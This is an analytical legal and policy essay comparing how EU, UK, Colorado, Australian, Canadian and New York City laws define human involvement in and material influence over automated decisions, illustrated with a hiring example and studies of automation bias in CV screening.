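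In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's wording, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would instead allow organisations to make such decisions, but only under one of those exceptions. The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

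European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaigning organisations, objects to both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality.

The objection to wording the rule as a permission is the weaker of the two. "You may not do this unless" and "you may do this only if" allow the same things when followed by the same conditions. The new wording might have been clearer, because nobody could read it as a right that people lose by failing to object. The change in wording could still influence judges in borderline cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

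The change to the contract exception would have made a bigger difference. People approved loans and hired staff long before computers existed, so if automation is never necessary when a person could decide instead, hardly any automated decision is necessary for a contract. The Commission had a reasonable point. But under its proposal, an organisation would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* options without having to explain why a person couldn't make the decision, so "necessary" would come close to meaning "useful".

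Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, takes the opposite view to EDRi and calls the contract change the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He writes from the perspective of a think tank that had urged the EU to curb regulators' readings of the GDPR, which it considers too strict.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, has rejected most of the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the Council's first compromise had removed the new structure. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrites the article but keeps the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

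The contract change has partly survived. Barczentewicz points out that the Council moved it from the article into a recital, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them. The recital in the Council of the European Union's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), provides that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. A court that relied on the recital could reach roughly the result the Commission wanted.

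The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. Her report doesn't discuss Article 22, so the October text is worth checking for changes since June. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law until the institutions reach an agreement.

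### The nominal reviewer

The main objection to these tests is that Article 22 and the UK safeguards apply in full if no person was meaningfully involved, and otherwise not at all. An employer that wants to avoid them can therefore pay someone to approve whatever the system produces. The applicant is no better off, and may be worse off, because the employer no longer has to offer a proper review afterwards.

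Regulators don't count a nominal reviewer as human involvement. The EU guidelines treat nominal review as fabricated involvement, and the ICO requires involvement that is active and "not just a token gesture". The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the person took part.

The law covers the crudest form of token review, since someone who approves 500 rejections without opening a file fails most of the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement. But outsiders can't see whether this has happened. An applicant receives the same email whether a recruiter read the application for ten minutes or not at all, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence. The Uber ruling helps, because a company that cannot show what its reviewers did may lose, but the drivers had to go through two courts to win it.

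The reply works less well when the reviewer is sincere but defers too much. The AP imagines an assessor who interviews a candidate and concludes that the candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the candidate 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The assessor can't explain their own impression as neatly as a number and starts to doubt it. If they then follow the score, their involvement was meaningful on paper, because they had the authority, the training and more information than the algorithm. Yet the algorithm may well have determined the result.

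Employers can also limit a reviewer's freedom without changing their formal powers. In another of the AP's examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Each assessor can still approve any particular claim but knows they can't approve many.

A yes-or-no test lets organisations know their duties before they start, whereas duties that varied with the exact degree of human influence would be very hard to apply to thousands of cases. The incentive to cheat depends on what an organisation gains by it. In the EU, adding a nominal reviewer might turn a forbidden decision into a lawful one. In the UK, it usually saves only the work of telling people, listening to them and reviewing the cases they challenge. A more permissive law may therefore lead organisations to label their decisions more honestly, but it does so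 by removing some of the protections they had reason to evade.

### Testing the two stages of the hiring example

The 600 automatic rejections are easy to classify. Nobody looked at the applications, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. Someone at the employer chose the cut-off of 40, but that was part of designing the process. The rejections are therefore solely automated under EU and UK law, and under California law the tool has plainly replaced human decision-making.

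An EU employer would then need an exception. Consent is doubtful, since applicants may feel they can't refuse without losing their chance at the job. The employer could argue that automatic screening is necessary to enter into a contract with whoever it hires. The EU regulators' guidelines accept that this may be true when an employer gets tens of thousands of applications, but the argument is much weaker for 1,000, because one recruiter spending five minutes on each could read them all in a little over two working weeks. The Commission's original proposal would have made that calculation largely irrelevant.

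A UK employer can reject the 600 applicants automatically if it provides the safeguards and the decisions don't rest on specially protected data. The employer is less certain to meet the second condition after the third retraining, when the tool starts to penalise career gaps. If an applicant's CV explains that a gap was due to cancer treatment, and the tool uses that explanation, the rejection may rest partly on health data, and the employer could be making a prohibited kind of decision without anyone having chosen to.

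The recruiter's stage is harder to classify. The recruiter departed from the tool's ranking for three of the 50 people invited to interview, which shows that the recruiter had the power to disagree and used it. Their agreement on the other 47 doesn't show that the review was meaningless, because a good recruiter and a good tool should agree often.

Inviting three lower-ranked applicants doesn't show that the recruiter considered everyone. Suppose the three were ranked 51st, 52nd and 53rd. The recruiter may have read down the list from the highest score and stopped after finding 50 people to invite. In that case nobody read the other 347 applications, and those rejections were solely automated even though a recruiter formally made them. If the three were ranked 120th, 260th and 390th, it is much more likely that the recruiter read the whole list. Because the ICO applies its criteria to each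 decision, a recruiter's work in one afternoon could include both solely automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement.

The employer's records ought to settle this. If they show that the recruiter reviewed all 400 applications in 200 minutes, each took 30 seconds on average, which might be enough to spot a missing qualification but hardly enough to question a score. The recruiter would also need to know roughly what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong. The review can't be meaningless just because the recruiter didn't know about the new penalty for career gaps, or no review of an imperfect system would count. But a recruiter who doesn't know that the tool changes every month would struggle to meet the ICO's fourth criterion.

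Article 22 might still apply in part to the EU employer even after a careful review. If the recruiter drew strongly on the scores, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that each score could itself be an automated decision.

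## Decisions that AI materially influences

If a recruiter carefully reads all 400 remaining applications, most of the rules on AI-made decisions don't apply to the employer, even if the scores strongly influenced who got an interview. Several newer laws cover such cases by imposing duties whenever a system's output has enough influence on a person's decision, even if that person was genuinely involved. The threshold varies. In Colorado the influence must be more than trivial, while in New York City the output generally must count for more than any other factor the employer considered.

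### Colorado's two-part test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. Most of its duties begin when an organisation uses the technology to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

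An output materially influences a decision only if it meets both limbs of the definition:

1. The decision-maker uses it as a factor, and the factor is more than *de minimis* (too small to matter).
2. It affects the outcome. The Act's examples are constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying "or otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

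The first part excludes a score that nobody looks at. The second is harder to apply. Suppose a recruiter reads an application, decides to reject it, and then sees a low score. The score may have made the recruiter more confident, but on a strict reading it didn't affect the outcome, because the applicant would have been rejected anyway. The Act, however, treats changing how someone makes a decision as one way of affecting its outcome. On that looser reading, it might be enough that the recruiter started with the highest scorers or spent less time on the lowest. The looser reading is more practical, because nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done without the score.

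The Act also has two overlapping exclusions for tools that only handle information. The first excludes a tool from the definition of the technology if people use it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The second covers summarising and organising, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

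The first exclusion has no such condition, which is a weakness. A summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job could do more damage than a mediocre score. The applicant might argue that choosing what to leave out goes beyond summarising, but every summary leaves something out.

The exclusion for general-purpose chatbots is narrower. It applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank CVs intends that use, so the exclusion shouldn't apply.

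The attorney general must adopt rules on the Act's disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but does not have to clarify "materially influence". The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on the phrase. The law firm Ogletree reports that the office also asked how to divide responsibilities when an employer relies on a vendor's tool, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. The final rules may differ from the August draft, so anyone applying the Act should check the adopted version.

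### Review as a remedy

Under the EU and UK tests, a person's meaningful involvement before the decision can free an organisation from the special duties. In Colorado, the duties apply whenever the score materially influenced the result, no matter how good the recruiter was, so an employer gains very little by adding a nominal reviewer.

The employer must tell applicants that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must also describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and explain how to find out more. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must:

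- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, types of input and principal factors.

"Primary evidence" presumably means the application itself, so a reviewer who only rechecks the score would fall short. The third requirement has no exact counterpart in the ICO's criteria, which mostly describe what a reviewer must be able to do, whereas Colorado also prohibits certain conduct by the reviewer. This prohibition addresses reviewers who are sincere but defer too much, though deference is hard to tell from agreement.

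The employer has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer that has turned down 950 people for one job could argue that reviewing them all would not be reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually first give a business 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

The right to correction doesn't help the applicants with career gaps, because their CVs are accurate and the right doesn't extend to scores or predictions. Their best chance under the Act is a human review, but the reviewer will notice the new penalty only if somebody has worked out that career gaps are now among the principal factors. The employer still can't avoid the duties by saying that it never intended the penalty, since material influence depends on what the output did, not on what anyone intended.

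Applicants can still sue under discrimination law. The Act has courts divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. With some exceptions, the two can't use a contract to make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

### What happened to "substantial factor"

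The Act replaced a 2024 Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-205, which covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Goodwin, suggests that the new threshold may be lower, because a factor can be more than *de minimis* without being substantial.

That is true of the ordinary meaning of the words, but the 2024 law defined a substantial factor as one that an AI system generated, that assisted in making the decision, and that was *capable* of altering the outcome. A factor could meet that definition without changing the outcome. Goodwin bases its comparison on the first part of the new test, but the second part requires the output to actually affect the outcome. In that respect the new test is stricter, unless the attorney general or the courts adopt the looser reading.

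The new Act also reaches more organisations, because it covers some software that isn't AI and, as Goodwin explains, drops exemptions for banks and credit unions. But it demands less of each organisation, since it removes the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes that the 2024 law required. Goodwin expects many organisations to keep testing their tools anyway, because they can no longer use contracts to pass on the cost of their own discrimination.

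### Australia's "key factor"

Australia's rule, in Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 of the Privacy Act, starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" one. It covers only programs that use an individual's personal information, and only decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that individual's rights or interests, for better or worse.

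Parliament's explanatory memorandum, which the OAIC quotes, defines "substantially" to mean that the program's contribution is a key factor in facilitating the human's decision, and "directly" to mean that the contribution has a direct connection with making the decision.

The OAIC illustrates the difference with two spreadsheet formulas. One scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and a worker relies on the scores to decide whom to help first. That formula is both directly and substantially related to the decision. The other only turns a date of birth into an age, so it may be directly related to a decision but isn't substantially related to it.

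In the second example, if a benefit starts at 67, the applicant's age may settle the whole claim, and it's hard to think of a more "key" factor. The two formulas differ because anyone can predict and check an age, whereas the hotline formula evaluates the caller. The payment-card rule and the lettings platform in the ICO's examples differed in the same way, though the Australian test doesn't mention this difference.

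Colorado would probably treat the hotline differently. Its Act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, even if a spreadsheet formula puts a caller at the back of the queue.

### The chatbot that only recommends

In May 2026 the OAIC asked for views on a fictional agency that decides who can get aged-care support. Its staff use a chatbot called GPTea to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether each person is eligible. Staff always have oversight and make the final decision based on the recommendation.

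The Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, told the OAIC in July that this use appeared to meet the test. It thought the relationship might be less substantial if GPTea only pointed staff to documents to read or issues to investigate. It also warned that organisations might escape the rule by adding nominal human oversight to systems that in practice determine the result, and it wanted the regulator to give more weight to how a decision is actually made than to the formal process.

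The GPTea example is close to a real dispute. Lawyers for older Australians told the Law Council that an algorithm in the government's aged-care assessment tool sets applicants' funding bands, and that caseworkers have little authority to depart from them even though the law names the caseworkers as the decision-makers. People made 414 formal requests for review of the tool's results in under three months from November 2025. These requests suggest that the GPTea example is plausible, though they don't show that the tool's results were wrong.

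The regulator, the OAIC, announced its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that a human's final approval doesn't by itself take a decision outside the rule. If an AI tool assesses staff and recommends their bonuses, the rule may apply even if a manager approves every amount. Relevant factors include how much the person relies on the output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program fits into the decision process. On this approach, GPTea's recommendations very probably fall within the rule.

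According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, an AI summary alone generally would not materially influence a decision unless somebody used it to make or substantially inform a significant one. This approach is better than Colorado's because it depends on how the summary was used rather than on whether it was a summary.

Once the rule applies, Australian organisations need only describe in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions the programs make alone, and the kinds to which they contribute substantially and directly. The rule gives people no right to contest a decision, ask how the program assessed them or have a human review it. The OAIC calls the rule less onerous than a Western Australian law that requires the state's public bodies to notify people and lets people request human intervention.

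### The EU's exemption for minor influence

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four purposes:

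- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work a human has already finished
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment.

A recital describes a system without material influence as one that "does not have an impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome" of the decision, so almost any real effect on the reasoning would count as material influence. The recitals' examples of exempt uses are minor tasks, such as finding duplicate applications or translating documents.

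The exemption also doesn't cover most tools that judge people, because a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. A tool that scores job applicants profiles them, so its developer can't rely on the exemption even if recruiters give the scores little weight.

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, whereas Colorado and Australia look at how an organisation uses an output. The European approach lets a developer know its duties before selling anything, but it also leaves the company with the most to gain from an exemption to judge whether its system qualifies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a developer that thinks its listed system is exempt must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to drop the registration, which would have made these judgements much harder for outsiders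 to find.

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Goodwin mentions the May 2026 political agreement to delay parts of the Act, and the new date for these uses is 2 December 2027. Employers planning around that date should confirm it in the amended text.

How much influence a system has matters only if the law covers the type of decision, and laws differ on this too. The OAIC gives the example of a job site that shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men. The Law Council thought, on balance, that not showing the vacancy to a woman should count as a decision. The AI Act expressly lists targeted job advertising, but Colorado excludes advertising from consequential decisions, so the site could determine who hears about the job without triggering Colorado's Act.

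### Canada's graded duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private firms. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The directive can therefore apply even when an official considers every file and signs every decision. It would arguably cover Chinook, a tool used by visa officers, if displaying information from a file counts as assisting judgement.

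Canada can set such a low threshold because the duties depend on what is at stake. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little or no impact and effects that are brief and easy to reverse, to level IV, for decisions with very high, irreversible impacts. A system can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

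Departments still assess themselves with the questionnaire, though they have to publish the results. But a department that wants lighter duties has to argue that its decisions do little harm, which outsiders can often judge for themselves. Arguing about what an official was thinking doesn't reduce its duties.

### How New York City narrowed its law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

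"Substantially assist" could have covered most tools that recruiters rely on. However, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules in 2023 that limit the phrase to three situations. An employer substantially assists or replaces discretion only if it:

1. relies solely on the output
2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

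The second situation makes the law depend on weights that most recruiters never write down. Even written weights can hide how much the tool affects the ranking. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30% and the recruiter's marks for experience and motivation 35% each, all out of 100. The score isn't the heaviest criterion, so the law doesn't seem to apply. But if the tool's scores range from 40 to 100, while the recruiter gives everybody between 70 and 80 for the other two, the score can change an applicant's total by 18 points and the recruiter's two marks together by only seven. The tool then largely determines the ranking.

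Enforcement began in July 2023, and few employers seem to have concluded that the law applied to them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers couldn't call the rest violators, because an employer with no audit may not use such a tool, may consider its tool out of scope, or may be breaking the law. They called this uncertainty "null compliance".

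The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Like the department, the auditors lacked a complete view of how the companies used their tools, so these cases are only potential. But the gap means that the department's few findings are not good evidence of compliance.

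### The recruiter's choice under each test

The table applies these tests and those from the previous section to the recruiter's stage of the hiring example, assuming that the employer meets each law's location and size requirements.

| Law | How much the system must do | Does it cover the recruiter's choice of 50 from 400? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Decide without meaningful human involvement | No, for applications the recruiter properly considered. Yes, for any that nobody read. In the EU, the scores may also be decisions themselves. |
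| California's privacy regulations | Replace human decision-making | No, if the recruiter understood the scores, analysed them with other relevant information and could change the result. |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Be a more than trivial factor and affect the outcome | Almost certainly. |
| Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 | Be a key factor with a direct connection to the decision | Probably. The OAIC gives buying a system to rank applicants as an example of arranging for a program to make or assist a decision. |
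| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Affect the substance of the decision, or profile people | Yes, once the duties apply, because the tool profiles applicants. |
| Canada's directive | Assist or replace an official's judgement | No, for a private employer. Probably yes, for a federal department. |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule them | Unclear. It depends on how the recruiter weighed the scores. |

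The overlap between the recruiter's choices and the tool's ranking can't settle the New York question. Of the 50 people the recruiter invited, 47 were among the tool's 50 highest scorers, when chance alone would have produced about six. The choices and the scores are clearly connected, but perhaps only because the tool scored people on the same qualities the recruiter was looking for.

The employer could test this by giving the same applications to a second, similar recruiter without the scores. If the second recruiter also chose about 47 of the top 50, the scores probably made little difference. If the second recruiter chose only 25 of them, the first was probably relying heavily on the scores. One comparison wouldn't be proof, because recruiters differ, but repeating it with several would give the employer a reasonable estimate of the scores' influence. None of the laws in the table clearly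 requires this test.

### Too wide or too narrow

Some critics of these thresholds say that a low one catches ordinary software, while others say that a high one lets organisations decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply.

Australia's wording has been criticised as both too broad and too narrow. The OAIC reads "computer program" as covering much besides AI, including rule-based software and word-processing tools. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted to narrow the term to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", to cover decisions made without human oversight. The Law Council had earlier called the words "substantially and directly related" a "high and narrow" test that organisations would find difficult to apply.

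The Governance Institute's definition would be a mistake. Simple programs can do serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients after spreading their annual income evenly across the year, which takes only arithmetic and no machine learning. Limiting the rule to decisions without human oversight would also exclude most of the AI-informed decisions that the "substantially and directly related" wording is meant to cover. The term "computer program" is broad, but that does little harm by itself, because the program must still be a key factor in a significant decision.

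A stronger objection to the threshold's breadth is that if a great many processes meet it, organisations will protect themselves with uninformative notices. The Law Council predicted in 2024 that privacy policies would say something like "any information you provide may be used by a computer program to assist with your application". It nevertheless wants the OAIC to encourage disclosure in doubtful cases, which might well produce more such notices. Requiring organisations to name the decision and the program's role in it would help more than raising the threshold, because vague notices would be just as useless if fewer organisations had to write them.

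How low a threshold should be also depends on the duties it triggers. Adding a paragraph to a privacy policy costs little, so Australia could reasonably set its threshold lower than "key factor". An annual independent audit costs much more, so New York City had a better reason to exempt employers that give a score little weight. Canada avoids much of this trade-off by combining a low threshold with duties that increase with the stakes, but a government can impose that system more easily on its own departments than on thousands of businesses.

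The complaint about self-classification is the more serious of the two because an organisation can wrongly exclude itself without leaving a trace, as the researchers in New York found. The applicants who might complain don't know that a tool scored them. An organisation that wrongly includes itself wastes some money, but people can see the mistake.

A lower threshold doesn't end self-classification, because a Colorado employer can still call its tool's influence trivial. But that claim is hard to make about a score that appears beside every name on a recruiter's screen. It is much easier to claim that the score counted slightly less than experience, and that claim is almost impossible to disprove. A threshold should therefore depend as far as possible on facts an outsider can check, such as whether the recruiter saw the score before deciding.

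Colorado's attorney general could move the law in that direction, since the Colorado General Assembly expressly allowed the rules on material influence to include presumptions and objective indicators. One option is to presume that a score materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it first, and let the employer prove otherwise. This presumption would sometimes apply to a recruiter who ignored the scores. An employer could avoid it by hiding the scores until the recruiter had recorded a provisional choice. That record would also show how often the recruiter changed the choice after seeing the scores.

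## Who controls the outcome in practice

The recruiter in the hiring example has full formal authority over the last 400 applications and could invite any 50 of them. The recruiter's actual influence can't be inferred from job titles or written procedures, because it depends on what the recruiter knows, has time to check and is willing to overrule.

Formal authority over a decision can differ from control over it in practice, as it did for the police in Durham. When the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

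Politicians and regulators who set the long-term goals of public services influence outcomes without deciding any case, according to *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024). In a hiring system, the person who set the dashboard to sort applicants from highest score to lowest may have affected more applicants than the recruiter did.

### Measuring the influence of the scores

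Suppose the employer runs the comparison with recruiters who can't see the scores, and they invite 30 of the tool's 50 highest scorers on average, against 47 for the recruiter who could see them. Seeing the scores then accounts for 17 of the 50 places, or 34%. The 47 agreements break down like this:

- about 6 that random choice would produce (50 × 50 ÷ 400)
- about 24 more because recruiters and the tool look for similar qualities (30 − 6)
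- 17 because the recruiter saw the scores (47 − 30).

The 94% agreement rate can't show this by itself, because it would be the same whether the scores accounted for only one place or for 37.

At least 17 people got an interview because of the scores and at least 17 others lost one, but the scores could have caused further swaps that cancel out in the total. A less flattering description of the same result is that the scores removed 85% of the disagreement, since recruiters working alone gave 20 places to people outside the top 50 and the recruiter with scores gave only three.

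With five recruiters in each group and a standard deviation of four places between individuals, the estimate of 17 places would have a margin of error of about six either way. That is precise enough to show that the scores matter a lot, but not to distinguish 15 places from 19.

The comparison doesn't show whether the tool's influence was good. If the tool predicts performance better than recruiters do, the 17 changes may have improved the shortlist. To measure the effect of the career-gap penalty, the employer would have to give one group of recruiters scores from before the third retraining and another group scores from after it. If the first group invites nine applicants with career gaps and the second invites four, five people lost an interview because of the penalty, even though recruiters made every choice.

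### Two experiments on biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington and Indiana University, made this kind of comparison in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited US residents online and asked them to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

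Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with recommendations that the researchers had made balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The moderate bias either matched the preferences of real language models or reversed them. The final analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 scenarios. The table gives the estimated probability that participants favoured the white candidates.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
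|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. When its recommendations were completely one-sided, participants moved between two-thirds and four-fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the AI's. Some of the smaller differences between the moderate and unbiased conditions could be due to chance, but the one-sided recommendations had a clear effect for both kinds of job.

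Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor quality were much less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the screening seemed to increase selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect needs more study before the test can be treated as a remedy.

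The experiment has limits. Most participants had little or no professional stake in hiring, and some may not have been concentrating, since they picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 trials. The researchers discarded those trials. The trial without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness might have affected the comparison. Neither can explain much of the result, though, because participants saw the balanced and biased recommendations in random order, and the balanced ones led to choices similar to those made without AI.

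A more serious limit is that the candidates were equally good. Participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, so the experiment covers close calls but doesn't show whether people would accept a clearly worse candidate. Still, a recruiter cutting 400 applicants to 50 faces many close calls.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people with more experience and more reason to be careful. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned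 more if the applicants they chose had done well.

The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 had no AI, a second of 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third of 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

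These professionals followed the AI far less often than the American participants did. They chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed by two points, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Even so, the generic AI changed whom they favoured. Without AI, professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, they showed no such preference, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

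The experiments show that how often a reviewer agrees with a system is not a reliable sign of who controls the result. A reviewer can reject nearly half of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one group followed the AI so much more closely. The warning about discrimination, the money at stake, the participants' experience and the task could all have contributed.

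### When people do correct the system

People sometimes correct a system. In the American experiment, participants departed from completely one-sided recommendations by about 9 to 15 percentage points, but hardly at all from moderately biased ones. They may have noticed the bias when the AI recommended every candidate of one race. Wilson and colleagues also cite work by Cao and Huang that found less over-reliance on AI when tasks were easy, which fits the same explanation, since errors are easier to notice in easy tasks.

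The European professionals often overrode the AI, but their overrides didn't reliably correct discrimination. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they overrode the fair one partly to suit their own preferences. The fair AI seems to have corrected the professionals' own gender bias.

A reviewer is useful if they disagree with the system more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a tool makes 400 yes-or-no recommendations and 40 are wrong. A reviewer who reverses a quarter of all the recommendations at random fixes 10 mistakes and makes 90 new ones, leaving 120 errors. A reviewer who reverses a quarter of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones leaves about 34 errors, but looks far less independent because they reverse only about 14 recommendations instead of 100.

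An AI's wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system even when one knows enough to do better.

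This is a particular problem when the outcome is unforeseen. People would probably notice if a tool suddenly rejected every applicant with a career gap. But if it takes eight points off their scores, the ranking still looks sensible, and a recruiter who sees one application at a time has no obvious way to notice the pattern. Someone who looks at the results for all 1,000 applicants is much more likely to notice it, even though they decide none of the cases.

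### What the ICO found at employers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a recommendation, but they can't show how employers organise the work. The ICO gathered evidence on this from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its recruitment report, reports that employers generally required hiring managers to review scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand. The employers considered this meaningful human involvement, but they couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

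The ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review all of them, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions.

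The manager in this example may have a great deal of control over who succeeds but almost none over who fails. Overall agreement rates don't show this difference either. An employer could truthfully report that its managers turn down a third of the candidates the tool recommends, even if they never invite a candidate it marks red. To find out whether people can correct a wrongful rejection, the employer should count how many low scorers' files its managers open and how many of those candidates they invite.

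The volume of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person more than four working weeks. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had roughly that long per CV, and they copied the AI. An employer that wanted recruiters to judge applications independently might need to allow five or ten minutes for each, and would then lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

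The ICO studied processes rather than outcomes, so it can't say how many applicants lost a job they should have got. But its evidence is a good reason to be sceptical of surveys that ask organisations about their own oversight, because the employers it spoke to would presumably have said that they checked their systems' outputs. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight.

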